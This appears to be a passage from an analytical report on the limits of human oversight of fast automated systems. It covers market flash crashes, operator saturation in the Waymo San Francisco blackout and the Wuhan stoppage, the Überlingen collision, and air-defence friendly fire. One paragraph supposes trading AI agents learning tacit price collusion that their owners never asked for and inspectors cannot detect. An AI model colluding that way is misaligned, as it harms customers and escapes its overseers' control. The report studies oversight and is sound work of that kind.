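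These explanations are compatible, and Chilton concluded from the regulators' report that there was "no one culprit". It is harder to determine how much each cause contributed. To find out whether prices would have collapsed without the fund's order, or without the spoofing, investigators would have to simulate the afternoon's trading with one of them removed. They cannot do that reliably without the trading programs, which are private.

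The order of events is also uncertain. The E-mini records used by Kirilenko and colleagues time each trade only to the nearest second. They list the trades within each second in order, but do not show how these were interleaved with share trades on other exchanges. Fast traders can respond to a changed quote in two or three milliseconds, so over 300 successive reactions can fit into one second. If a firm cancelled its share orders in the same second as the E-mini fell, these records cannot show which happened first.

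The E-mini fell for about thirteen minutes, so people had time to see that something was wrong, and some had time to act. They had far less chance of understanding it, since even the regulators took almost five months to publish their findings.

### Price spikes shorter than a human reaction

Some price movements end before a person can notice them. In *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time* (2013), Johnson, Zhao and colleagues argue that such events are a sign of a market run by machines. An earlier version of their work, *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (2012), describes a search for such events in stock prices on several exchanges from 2006 to 2011. An event counted as extreme if the price moved at least ten times in a row in the same direction and changed by more than 0.8% in under 1.5 seconds.

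The search found 18,520 such events, or at least twelve per trading day on average. Very short events were the most common. About ten times as many lasted 100 to 200 milliseconds as lasted 900 to 1,000.

The sizes of events longer than a second followed a power law, meaning that doubling the size makes an event rarer by a constant factor. This pattern broke down when the sample included crashes shorter than about 650 milliseconds or upward spikes shorter than about 950. A chess grandmaster takes about 650 milliseconds to realise that her king is in checkmate, and people in many activities need about a second to notice a signal and respond physically. Johnson and colleagues therefore infer that both people and machines influence prices on longer time scales, but only machines do on shorter ones.

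The match with human reaction times is suggestive, but prices do not show who was trading. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that ruling out other explanations may require data on the identity of trades and the details of each exchange.

### Market rules and missing orders

Golub and colleagues studied 5,140 events that met nearly the same definition, from four especially volatile months in 2008 and 2010. They attributed most of these events to a more mundane cause, a gap in US market rules.

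US shares trade on many exchanges at once. The rules protect the best price displayed on each exchange, but not the next-best prices behind it. Suppose exchange A has buyers for 100 shares at $10.00 and for a few more at $9.95 and $9.90, while exchange B has buyers for 100 shares at $10.00 and for 5,000 at $9.99. A seller of several thousand shares must honour B's $10.00 bid but can ignore the much larger one at $9.99. If the seller sends all the remaining shares to A, the price there drops through $9.95 and $9.90 within milliseconds, even though B still has buyers at $9.99.

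An "intermarket sweep order" lets a trader execute on a chosen exchange without searching the others for a better price. Golub and colleagues linked 67.85% of the events to sweep orders and 4.64% to a similar gap in how exchanges forward orders to each other. They could not classify the remaining 27.51%. In one sweep-order case, in October 2008, the price of Goldman Sachs shares fell 1.6% in less than 400 milliseconds and immediately recovered. The fall consisted of 58 trades, and the last 57 were marked as sweep orders.

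Johnson and colleagues had argued that a faulty rule about crashes was unlikely to be the whole cause, because upward spikes were about as common as crashes. That is reasonable for rules that apply only to falling prices, but the gap in quote protection affects rising prices too. Golub and colleagues found 2,760 upward events and 2,380 downward ones. However, they identified only the type of order, not why traders sent it. They suspect high-frequency traders, so interacting programs may still have prompted some of the sweeps.

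More recent evidence also points away from chain reactions among machines. *Ultrafast Extreme Events* (Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr, 2025) examined 100 heavily traded US stocks per year and found 526 events in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021. Part of the increase came from a single day, 28 January 2021, when American Airlines stock alone had 444 events during a surge in demand from traders who had bet on falling prices and had to buy shares back.

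Many of the events took place soon after the main trading session opened or closed, when fewer orders are available. The difference between the best buying and selling prices tended to widen beforehand, and the biggest jumps in quotes came after relatively little trading. Henrichs and colleagues conclude that the usual cause is a brief shortage of orders. When traders cancel some orders, they leave gaps between the remaining prices, and the next order makes the price jump across a gap, whether a person or a machine sent it.

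This is good evidence that a spike does not need a long chain of reactions. It does not rule out interaction, because one program may have cancelled its offers in response to another, and the study lacked the full record of orders that could show this. If a single order causes a spike, there is still no time for anyone to intervene, but slowing down the reactions between programs would help less than changing the rules on orders.

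### Traders that act alike

Johnson and colleagues also built a model of how machine trading could produce large swings. In the model, *N* traders watch the last *m* movements of the price, and each has a few strategies and uses whichever has worked best recently. There are 2^(*m*+1) different strategies in total, so the number of strategies per trader is

η = 2^(*m*+1) / *N*.

Few traders share a strategy when η is well above 1, but when it is below 1 they crowd into the same strategies, and their trades add up like the changes in electricity use of devices that all follow one rule. For 1,000 traders, the model's formulas give a typical swing of about 30 units with 8,192 strategies (*m* = 12) and at least 144 units with 16 strategies (*m* = 3). Johnson and colleagues argue that very fast programs belong in the crowded case because they must be simple and can use little past information.

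The model shows that crowding could produce spikes, but not that it caused the observed ones. Henrichs and colleagues found that many of their events occurred when there was little trading, which is evidence against crowding as the main cause.

AI trading agents may crowd for a different reason. They can use far more information than a simple fast program, but agents from many firms may still make the same decision at the same time if they share an underlying model or training data. Darius and colleagues describe this kind of herding in their electricity-market scenario.

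In theory, agents could also learn to coordinate without communicating. Suppose two firms' programs offer to trade the same share, and each learns by trial and error. Whenever one offers customers a better price, the other matches it within milliseconds, so the first wins little extra business and earns less on each trade. Both may learn to stop offering better prices, even though neither owner asked for this. An inspector who looked for messages between the programs would find none. The arrangement might last for months, so people would have plenty of time to act, but they would have little reason to suspect that anything was wrong.

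### How much time a person has

The events in these studies range from less than a millionth of a second to several minutes.

| Process | Approximate time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| A specialised chip prepares a trade | 740 nanoseconds | Johnson and colleagues |
| A fast trader responds to a changed quote | 2–3 milliseconds | Golub and colleagues |
| An average very short crash or spike in four volatile months | 413 milliseconds | Golub and colleagues |
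| A chess grandmaster recognises checkmate | 650 milliseconds | Johnson and colleagues |
| A person notices a signal and reacts | 1 second | Johnson and colleagues |
| The exchange pauses E-mini trading in the Flash Crash | 5 seconds | Kirilenko and colleagues |
| The E-mini falls in the Flash Crash | 13 minutes | Kirilenko and colleagues |

A person can stop a disturbance only if they can notice it, decide what to do and act before it becomes too large. If a loss doubles every *d* seconds, the time it takes to grow from *x*, the size at which an alarm sounds, to *L*, the most a firm can bear, is

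*T* = *d* × log₂(*L*/*x*).

If an alarm sounds when a loss reaches 1% of the limit, the loss has to double about 6.6 more times to reach the limit. The supervisor has more than six minutes to act if the loss doubles every minute, but only 0.66 seconds if it doubles every 100 milliseconds, which is about as long as a chess grandmaster needs to recognise checkmate.

A more sensitive alarm gives the supervisor little extra time. If the loss doubles every tenth of a second, an alarm set at 0.1% of the limit instead of 1% sounds only a third of a second (3.3 doublings) earlier and probably produces more false alarms. Slowing the doubling tenfold would give the supervisor ten times as long to act.

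A supervisor usually needs much longer than a second to make a decision, because they have to work out whether a falling price reflects bad news, a faulty program or somebody else's large order. Some disturbances are also too sudden for an alarm based on gradual growth to catch in time. Henrichs and colleagues found that a single jump in the quoted price often accounted for most of an event.

### The "flash war" argument

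Some people fear that autonomous military systems could escalate a conflict as trading programs can accelerate a crash. One side's system might classify a movement as preparation for an attack and respond, and the other side's system might classify the response as an attack and retaliate before any commander understood the first move. Gizmodo's *A new digital world is emerging that's too fast for us* reports that Johnson has a similar worry about cyber-warfare, in which rival programs might interact beyond human control and bring down computer networks or energy infrastructure.

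This "flash war" argument is an analogy, and the evidence about stock prices does not show how likely such a war is. The analogy is somewhat plausible because rival armed forces, like trading firms, keep their programs secret and cannot test them together. They may also hesitate to slow their own systems down if they expect the other side to react faster. Their position is worse than that of traders in one respect, because two hostile states have no shared operator that could pause both sides, as the exchange could when it stopped all E-mini trading at once.

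The comparison is weaker in other respects. Trading programs normally buy and sell without human approval, whereas a government can require a person to approve a weapon's use before it fires. Ships, aircraft and missiles also take time to travel, which may give commanders minutes or hours to intervene. The argument is therefore most plausible for cyber-attacks and for defensive weapons that must fire within seconds to be useful.

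## Operators who supervise more machines than they can answer

The supervisor of a trading program may lose control because the program reacts in milliseconds. A robotaxi stopped at a junction allows much more time, and a person may need only a few seconds to help it, but that person may be busy with other cars. When requests for human attention arrive faster than people can answer them, a state called saturation, people cannot decide in time even if each decision is easy.

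Companies have a strong incentive to keep operators close to saturation. A driverless car with its own full-time supervisor saves no labour, so the business depends on each person supervising many machines.

### Fan-out

Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, define fan-out as the number of robots one person can operate at once. It depends on neglect time and interaction time. Neglect time is how long a robot keeps working acceptably without attention, and Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, treat it as a measure of the robot's autonomy. Interaction time is how long a person needs to get the robot working properly again.

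Suppose a delivery robot works for ten minutes and then needs 30 seconds of help. During those ten minutes the operator can give 30 seconds each to 20 other robots, and then the original robot needs help again. One person can therefore serve 21 robots. With neglect time *NT* and interaction time *IT*, the general formula is

fan-out = *NT*/*IT* + 1.

Machines also have to wait for attention. Corbin, Kunzi and Yue (2009), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAV's*, list the delays: the operator may be solving the machine's problem, may be dealing with other machines, or may not yet have responded to a new situation. Interaction time already covers the solving. If the other delays add up to a waiting time *WT*, the formula becomes

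fan-out = *NT*/(*IT* + *WT*) + 1.

An operator who takes 30 seconds to realise that a robot has stopped can serve 11 robots instead of 21. The formula counts the time a robot spends waiting as time the operator is busy. That is reasonable when the operator is working out what has happened, but only a rough approximation when the robot is in a queue.

In a drone simulation, Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, found that including waiting times cut the predicted number of drones per operator by up to 67%. The main delay came from operators losing track of the situation. Capacity still fell by 36% in a highly automated system, where queues should have been short because the operator was involved only in exceptional cases.

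Even without such lapses, 21 robots is too many for one person in practice, because the calculation assumes that the robots take turns perfectly. If the times vary at random (exponentially, in the standard queueing model), an average of 3.6 robots stand still even though the operator is idle 13% of the time, because sometimes several robots need help at once and sometimes none do. Simulations by Whetten, Goodrich and Guo also suggest that operators may be more effective when they work below their maximum capacity.

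Fan-out also changes with conditions. If something shortens every robot's neglect time from ten minutes to two, the same operator can serve only 5 of the 21 robots they supervise.

### One commander and a hundred robots

The best-known field test of a very high ratio of robots to operators comes from OFFSET, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA that developed swarms of small drones and ground robots for use in cities. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) describes its final field exercise, at a US military training site built to resemble a town, where one team's "swarm commander" used a virtual-reality display to run missions with about 100 robots.

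Adams and colleagues collected both the commander's own workload ratings and objective measurements. An algorithm then estimated overall workload from five components: cognitive, visual, auditory, speech and physical. The estimates frequently crossed the threshold for overload, but the commander still completed the missions, often in difficult conditions.

The commander typically assigned a task, such as watching a building, to a group of robots, and software worked out what each robot should do. If 100 robots work in ten groups, the commander needs a fan-out of only 10. But a commander who thinks in groups may not notice what is happening to a single robot.

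The exercise showed that the ratio is possible, but a commander from the team that built the system is not a typical operator. One exercise also cannot show how often such missions would fail. The mission did not depend on every robot, either. A swarm can often lose a few drones and still watch the building, whereas a robotaxi company has to deal with every car that stops in a road.

### The cases that automation leaves to people

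*Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, is the classic account of how automation affects operators, and draws mainly on industrial plants. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, who must also watch the automatic system and take over when it fails. But people lose skills they rarely use, and even a motivated person cannot watch for much more than half an hour if almost nothing happens on the display. When the operator has to take over, something unusual has probably gone wrong, so the job needs more skill than before. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need intervention, may need the greatest investment in training.

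Better automation tends to remove the easy requests, which can limit any gain in fan-out. If an improvement raises neglect time from 10 minutes to 40, but the remaining problems take two minutes to solve instead of 30 seconds, one person can still serve only 21 machines. A company that counted only the longer neglect time would assign that person 81.

The situation of remote staff who answer requests all day differs somewhat from the one Bainbridge described, because they get regular practice and do not watch a quiet display. Their rare, hard case may be easy requests that all arrive at once.

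### The San Francisco blackout of 20 December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation owned by the electricity company PG&E contributed to a power cut across nearly a third of San Francisco. Many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, the largest US robotaxi operator, reported in a regulatory filing (2026) that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m.

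Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. In some cases a car also sends a remote-assistance agent a request to confirm that it is safe to cross, and waits for an answer. Waiting is the car's safe state, the condition a machine enters when it cannot continue. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a public account of the blackout, explains that the company introduced these checks as a precaution when its service was new and that they had worked well in smaller power cuts.

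Some signals were dark by noon, but Waymo reported no notable problems at them for the first few hours. Around 3 p.m. it began returning cars to its depots because its own buildings had lost power. About 5 p.m. confirmation requests rose well above normal, and agents fell behind. Cars waited at junctions and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5:55 p.m. and tried to park its cars or bring them back.

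The city's records suggest that the trouble started earlier. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), filed also on behalf of the police, fire and emergency departments, describes firefighters arriving at the burning substation at 2:20 p.m. and having to move a Waymo before other fire engines could get through. Emergency dispatchers began calling Waymo's hotline for first responders at roughly 3 p.m. These reports show that people outside the company were already dealing with cars that had not handled dark signals well, but they do not disprove Waymo's claim that its cars handled most such signals well at first.

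Two more emergencies followed just as the backlog grew:

- At 5:14 p.m. dispatchers sent an ambulance to a location near 7th Street, and a disabled Waymo stopped it on the way. Staff called the hotline at 5:28 and again at 5:55. The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late.
- At 5:32 p.m. firefighters set out for a fire near Grant Avenue. The first unit arrived in four minutes, but a Waymo blocked another. A dispatcher called the hotline at 5:43 and was still on hold at 5:53.

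The mayor, Daniel Lurie, texted Waymo's co-chief executive about the Grant Avenue car at 5:46 p.m., according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026). He sent five messages in three hours. She replied at 8:24 that all the locations he had named were clear.

Waymo's stopped cars also took up the time of 911 dispatchers, who made 31 calls to the company's hotline. The calls lasted two hours and 36 minutes in total, most of it spent on hold, and one lasted 53 minutes. Meanwhile, the 911 centre received 3,978 calls, against a daily average of 2,785, and the fire department's calls rose by 58%. Few of those calls concerned robotaxis, but dispatchers on hold with Waymo had less time for the other calls.

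Passengers also had trouble reaching anyone. Fortune (2025) interviewed a rider whose car had stopped among pedestrians crossing a street without traffic lights. He tried customer support for about three minutes, gave up because so many other passengers were calling, and got out.

A firefighter facing a stopped driverless car may know what to do but needs the company's cooperation to do it. Under the fire department's usual procedure, firefighters first try hand signals, then speak to the company through the car's external speaker. If a remote agent cannot move the car, the company may release it so that the firefighters can drive it away. When nobody answers, the firefighters lack effective control of the road, even though a remote agent might need only a minute to help them.

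### How many cars stopped

Waymo recorded 1,593 stoppages among 829 cars, or nearly two per car. California defines a stoppage as a stop of at least 120 seconds in which the car cannot proceed without outside help. Many reports incorrectly state that more than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, repeated this error in its official summary of a later hearing, as did KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). The Voice of San Francisco correctly explained the difference between stoppages and cars.

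Waymo pointed out that even the corrected number includes some stops unrelated to dark signals, such as those in ordinary traffic jams or behind other vehicles. In more than 96% of cases the car eventually drove on by itself. Waymo also reported that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

People had to retrieve the remaining cars in person, at least 63 times according to SFCTA. Waymo told KQED that its own roadside crews or tow trucks retrieved cars 62 times and that first responders moved two more. The city's filing includes at least four incidents in which first responders recorded moving a car. The difference is small, and the city probably missed some cases because its staff put emergencies ahead of paperwork.

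For the same reason, the city could not measure the total effect of the stopped cars. It identified 42 separate reports involving autonomous vehicles between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Seven of them concerned Waymos blocking public transport, and one blockage delayed a transit vehicle by 41 minutes. Most reports came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended service, which stops new trips but does not clear cars already waiting at junctions.

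The most useful missing figure is how long each car stood still. Each of the 1,593 stops lasted at least two minutes, so they add up to at least 53 hours, but the true total could be far higher. At first Waymo would not give the number of stops. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that a representative cited "trade secret" concerns at a regulatory conference in January. The company released the number three weeks later.

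### Why a small increase in requests can stop a fleet

A simple calculation shows how a fleet that normally runs smoothly can become saturated. Suppose 1,000 cars share 70 remote agents and each request takes an agent 30 seconds, so the agents can answer at most 140 requests a minute. Each car drives for *T* minutes, sends a request, and stands still until an agent has dealt with it. The numbers are illustrative and do not describe Waymo's operations that night.

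If *T* is ten minutes, each car completes a cycle of driving and getting help every 10.5 minutes. The fleet sends about 95 requests a minute (1,000/10.5), which the agents can easily handle. Each stop lasts half a minute, so about 48 cars are stationary at any moment.

If *T* falls to five minutes, the cars would send about 182 requests a minute if they all got immediate help. The agents can answer only 140, so a queue grows until the cars still moving send 140 requests a minute, because a waiting car does not send another request. Each moving car sends one request every five minutes, so the queue stops growing when 140 × 5 = 700 cars are moving and the other 300 are stationary. If *T* falls to two minutes, only 140 × 2 = 280 cars can keep moving, and 720 are stationary.

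| Driving time between requests | Requests answered per minute | Cars moving | Cars stationary | Average stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 95 | 952 | 48 | 30 seconds |
| 5 minutes | 140 | 700 | 300 | about 2 minutes |
| 2 minutes | 140 | 280 | 720 | about 5 minutes |

The agents become saturated when cars drive for less than about 6.6 minutes between requests. Above that point, more frequent requests mainly make the agents busier and have little visible effect on the streets. Below it, every further reduction leaves more cars stopped. The fan-out formula gives the same limit, since at 6.6 minutes one agent can serve about 14 cars, the number per agent in this fleet. California's statistics would also change abruptly, because almost no stop would last the required two minutes with ten minutes between requests, but the average stop would with five.

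Slower answers have a similar effect. If confusing scenes make agents take 45 seconds per request, they can answer only 93 a minute, and even the fleet that drives for ten minutes between requests is at its limit.

A car stopped in a junction can then cause further requests, because it blocks the lane behind it and other robotaxis may need help getting around it. This shortens *T* for the whole fleet. Suppose 300 stopped cars cause enough congestion to reduce *T* from ten minutes to five. The fleet then has two stable states. With 48 cars stopped, requests are rare enough for the number to stay at 48, but with 300 stopped, they are frequent enough to keep it at 300. A temporary disturbance could therefore cause a metastable failure in which human attention is the overloaded resource.

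Waymo has acknowledged part of this loop, saying that delayed answers left cars standing and added to congestion. It is unclear whether that congestion produced many more requests, because Waymo has not published request counts over time. The blackout was also still going on, so dark traffic signals alone could have kept the number of requests high.

Hiring more agents helps less than reducing requests. If the cars in a fleet of 1,000 drive for only two minutes between requests, 440 are stationary even with 140 agents instead of 70. Restoring the ten-minute interval reduces that to 48 with the original 70 agents. Withdrawing cars early also reduces service very little. At five minutes between requests, a fleet of 770 has no queue and keeps 700 cars moving, as many as the fleet of 1,000, where the extra 230 cars stand in the street.

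### The hearing and the remedies

San Francisco's Board of Supervisors questioned Waymo at a committee hearing on 2 March 2026. The company apologised and accepted responsibility for poor communication with the city. Its managers said that they had delayed cancelling trips because they wanted passengers to reach their destinations, and that PG&E's estimates of when power would return had been too optimistic. They would not disclose the ratio of remote staff to cars or say when the company would have more capacity to respond.

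Waymo has mainly tried to reduce the number of requests its cars send. An internal alarm now sounds when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. Staff can also mark a region as having a blackout, so that cars there rarely or never need to send a request. Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, quotes a Waymo manager telling the hearing that cars "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" in such cases. William Riggs, an engineering professor quoted by Mass Transit, argued that letting the cars proceed without the extra check could have prevented the jams.

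The calculation supports this remedy for another blackout, but the remedy removes a human check that Waymo once thought worth having, and it applies only to dark signals. The city is more worried about a major earthquake, in which gas leaks, fires and blocked roads could produce many different requests at once. It wants regulators to require emergency plans that companies test with local agencies. The city's filing describes a smaller incident on 8 June 2025, when dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls to Waymo without getting an effective response, and the mayor had to text the company.

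A state law required companies, starting in July 2026, to have a phone line on which first responders can reach a human operator within 30 seconds. That should help with calls like the 53-minute one, but only if the person who answers can get the car moved.

Later incidents also had other causes. *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) reports that Waymos idling in holiday gridlock in July ran out of power and blocked traffic for hours. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that flooded streets stopped several cars and caused jams in November, and that Waymo paused its service in the city. A remote agent's advice cannot fix a dead battery or a flooded street, so cars like these may need a crew on site, which takes much longer to arrive than a message.

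### How many people are on duty

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that, as of 17 February 2026, about 70 remote-assistance agents were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. That is about 43 cars per agent, though not every car is on the road at once. If all 3,000 were driving and each request took 30 seconds, the agents could keep up only if the average car went at least 21 minutes between requests. These are global figures from two months after the blackout, so they do not show how many agents were available to San Francisco that evening.

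Nobody outside the companies can check whether the real interval is longer than that. Senator Edward J. Markey of Massachusetts asked seven autonomous-vehicle companies how often their cars need remote help, and all seven refused to disclose it, according to his office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Without the frequency of requests, a ratio of cars to agents is little help in judging the risk of saturation. The companies treat the figure as commercially sensitive, and Waymo argues that the raw number is misleading because its cars resolve the vast majority of requests before an agent answers.

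That argument holds on ordinary days, because a car that can drop its request does not need to wait and a slow answer does no harm. But during the blackout some cars did wait for confirmation, so dropped requests did not ease the agents' workload as usual when they were busiest.

The pool of agents able to handle a given request may also be smaller than it appears, because Waymo certifies agents for particular kinds of request. An agent certified only to confirm that a seat is clean, for example, cannot help a car at a dark junction. A specialised team based in the United States handles collisions, police and towing. Sharing agents among cities evens out random peaks in demand, but a large emergency in one city can then delay answers to cars elsewhere.

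Markey's office gives much attention to the half of Waymo's agents who work in the Philippines, partly because messages take longer to reach them. Waymo puts the typical one-way delay at 250 milliseconds, compared with 150 for agents in the United States. The extra tenth of a second is negligible compared with a queue that lasts minutes. It could matter if agents drove the cars, but they give advice, which the vehicle's software can reject. Where agents work may matter for other reasons, such as knowledge of local roads, but it probably did little to cause the backlog.

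The companies' letters to Markey describe other ways of handling an overload. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information*, explains that a driverless truck whose request goes unanswered should carry out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the motorway. This works if there is somewhere to pull over, which a car in a crowded junction may not have. According to its letter, Zoox monitors how busy its remote staff are in real time and, when they are overloaded, brings in more staff, transfers work to another centre or reduces the number of available robotaxis. Reducing the number of cars is the approach that has little downside in the calculation above, provided the company does it before the queue forms.

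Markey asked the federal road-safety regulator to investigate the industry's use of remote assistance and began drafting legislation, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*.

### The Wuhan stoppage of 31 March 2026

On the evening of 31 March 2026, robotaxis run by Apollo Go, a service of the Chinese technology company Baidu, stopped in the middle of roads across Wuhan. Police received the first reports at 8:57 p.m., and officers and Apollo Go staff responded, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) reports that a traffic police officer said at least 100 cars were affected. Nobody was injured.

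The Wuhan stoppage looked much like the one in San Francisco, but the mechanism was probably different. In San Francisco, a single Waymo at a dark signal would normally have got an answer from a remote agent within seconds and driven on. The blackout was a shared cause, but the delays stretched to minutes because hundreds of cars interacted through the queue for the same agents. In Wuhan, police attributed the stoppage to a "system failure" while the investigation continued. If that is right, it was a common-cause failure, and each car would have stopped even if it had been the only one in the city. More remote agents might have prevented much of the San Francisco backlog, but they could not have prevented the Wuhan stoppage unless they could override whatever had failed.

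The passengers still had too few people to help them. Local media reported that some stayed in the cars for nearly two hours. They could open the doors, but some did not want to step out into heavy traffic and called the police instead. Helping them meant sending people to each car, which is far slower than answering a request on a screen. If 20 crews had each needed 20 minutes per car, for example, they would have taken 100 minutes to attend to 100 cars.

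## Conflicting instructions in human-machine teams

A process can have too many controllers as well as too few. Suppose a robot and a forklift are heading towards each other in a warehouse aisle. The supervisor tells the forklift driver to pull over to the north side, just as the robot's collision-avoidance software steers the robot to the same side. Either move alone would clear the path, but together they cause a crash.

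Both controllers acted sensibly given the information they had. The supervisor did not know that the robot was about to turn, and the robot's software had no record of her order. Designers often add a second controller to catch mistakes, but every extra controller can conflict with the others. Ford's load balancer and power optimiser conflicted with no person involved, but in a human-machine team, a person may receive both instructions and have only seconds to choose between them.

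### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner flying from Moscow to Barcelona collided with a Boeing 757 cargo plane over Überlingen in southern Germany. All 71 people on board died, 69 in the Tupolev and two pilots in the 757, according to the FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*. Germany's accident investigation bureau, the BFU, published the official account in 2004 as *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02*.

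*Tu154M and B757, midair collision, near Überlingen, Lake Constance, Germany, July 2002* reports that the night was clear and the two planes were the only aircraft in that sector of upper airspace. But they were on crossing paths at the same altitude, about 36,000 feet. A controller working alone in Zürich for Skyguide, the Swiss air traffic service, was responsible for both and was also handling another airliner.

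Both planes carried TCAS, a collision-avoidance system that works independently of controllers. When two aircraft with TCAS are about to collide, the system tells one crew to climb and the other to descend. According to Learmount, an aviation journalist, the Tupolev's crew received opposite orders from TCAS and the controller. The sequence took 43 seconds.

| Seconds before collision | Event |
|---|---|
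| 43 | The controller tells the Tupolev to descend quickly. The crew does not reply, but obeys within seven seconds. |
| 36 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb and the 757 to descend. The 757 descends at once, and the Tupolev also keeps descending. |
| 29 | The controller repeats his order, and the Tupolev's crew acknowledges it. |
| 13 | The 757's crew tells the controller that it is descending because of TCAS. |
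| 8 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb faster. |
| 0 | The planes collide at 34,890 feet. |

On the cockpit recording, one member of the Tupolev's crew points out that the system says to climb. Another replies that the controller is guiding them down.

The controller's order would have worked if the 757 had stayed level. He did not know that it was descending, because TCAS issues its advisories only to the pilots, and he did not respond to the 757's late report. TCAS had no information about his order. The 757's pilots followed their TCAS advisory and had no reason to expect the Tupolev's pilots to do the opposite of their own.

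Only the Tupolev's crew had both instructions. They could in principle have worked out that the 757 had been told to descend, since TCAS gives the two aircraft opposite advice, but they had about half a minute, at night, while a controller was urging them to descend. In terms of the five conditions of local control, the controller could not observe the TCAS instructions, and the crew could observe the conflict but did not understand what it implied.

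### Which instruction comes first

The controller planned for the Tupolev to descend while the 757 stayed level. TCAS directed the Tupolev to climb and the 757 to descend. The outcome depended on which plan each crew followed.

| | 757 stays level (controller's plan) | 757 descends (TCAS plan) |
|---|---|---|
| **Tupolev descends (controller's plan)** | The planes move apart | Both descend and collide |
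| **Tupolev climbs (TCAS plan)** | The planes move apart | The planes move apart |

Either plan would have worked if both crews had followed it, so the pilots needed a common rule more than better advice. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that the BFU found the rules of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) ambiguous, and that national regulators and equipment makers had interpreted them differently. The BFU criticised Skyguide most widely, and the company accepted that it had not run its controller training and safety management properly.

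ICAO now says that pilots should follow TCAS even when a controller tells them to do something else. Code7700, a website for professional pilots, notes that pilots trained in the United States already did this.

There are good reasons for ICAO's rule to favour TCAS, although giving priority to the controller would also have removed the ambiguity. TCAS coordinates both aircraft and reassesses the situation about once a second, whereas a controller has to speak to one crew at a time. More importantly, TCAS orders a climb or descent only when the controller has already failed to keep the planes apart, so giving the controller priority would mean overriding the backup when it is needed.

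The rule has limits. TCAS cannot detect an aircraft without a working transponder, the radio device that answers its signals. It also still depends on pilots to follow its advice, although later versions are better at reversing that advice when one aircraft does the opposite.

### Human control of air-defence systems

A rule that always favours the machine is much harder to defend when the machine may recommend shooting something down. In *Meaning-less Human Control*, Bode and Watts (2021) examined how human control has changed in air defence, where at least 89 armed forces use systems that can identify, track and intercept aircraft or missiles. They catalogued the automated and autonomous features of 28 of these systems. They also studied four systems that had brought down airliners or friendly military aircraft, including the one aboard the US cruiser that destroyed Iran Air Flight 655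 in 1988.

Bode and Watts conclude that as machines took over more tasks, operators went from controlling the systems to passively supervising them. The tasks left to people are few but "impossibly complex", because an operator must judge within seconds whether the system has classified an object correctly. This is close to Bainbridge's argument about industrial plants, but here operators have much less time to decide and lives are at stake if they are wrong.

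Bode and Watts call such control "meaningless" in two senses. The speed of the system, the complexity of its tasks and the demands on operators' attention prevent operators from deliberating. Human control has also come to mean less, since each new automated feature makes a smaller human role seem normal. They argue that this has created an unspoken international standard, which could undermine the negotiations on autonomous weapons before governments have agreed on anything.

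One proposal sets three conditions for meaningful control of a particular decision to fire. Operators must understand how the system selects targets, including its known weaknesses. They must understand the situation around them. They must also be able to scrutinise the machine's judgement instead of simply trusting it. The proposal adds that they should be able to call off an attack.

Scrutiny is the most demanding of these conditions because it requires information independent of the judgement being checked. An operator who sees only a symbol labelled "missile" can accept or reject the label, but has little basis for doing either. The four case studies are good evidence of how control can break down in this way, but much weaker evidence of how often it does, because Bode and Watts chose systems already involved in disasters.

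### The Patriot shootings of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. Two British airmen died when a Patriot hit their Tornado on 23 March, and a US Navy pilot died when Patriots hit an F/A-18 on 2 April. Between these incidents, a US F-16 pilot attacked a Patriot radar that had locked on to the F-16.

A Patriot battery depends on several sources of information. Its own radar tracks objects, and a computer classifies them by how they move. A separate system sends a radio challenge that friendly aircraft should answer automatically. Data links to headquarters and other units provide a wider picture of who is flying where. The Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when several of these sources failed together. A British military inquiry found causes of three kinds:

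- **Machine.** The Patriot's computer classified the Tornado as a missile of the type that homes in on radars. Its criteria were very broad, because they had to cover many such missiles from around the world. The Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed without warning its crew.
- **Network.** The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the operators lacked the wider picture of the airspace. They also had no codes for one of the two identification modes that the Tornado could have answered.
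- **Human.** The operators had about a minute to decide. Their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, with little practice in recognising false alarms.

The operators followed their rules for self-defence. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

This last finding supports a rival explanation, that what happened was mostly due to training and doctrine. John Hawley, a psychologist who worked on the Patriot for the US Army, has argued that the army gave crews too much confidence in automation and drilled them in routines instead of teaching them to evaluate the system's output. On this view, the system's error was predictable, and a better-prepared crew would have caught it.

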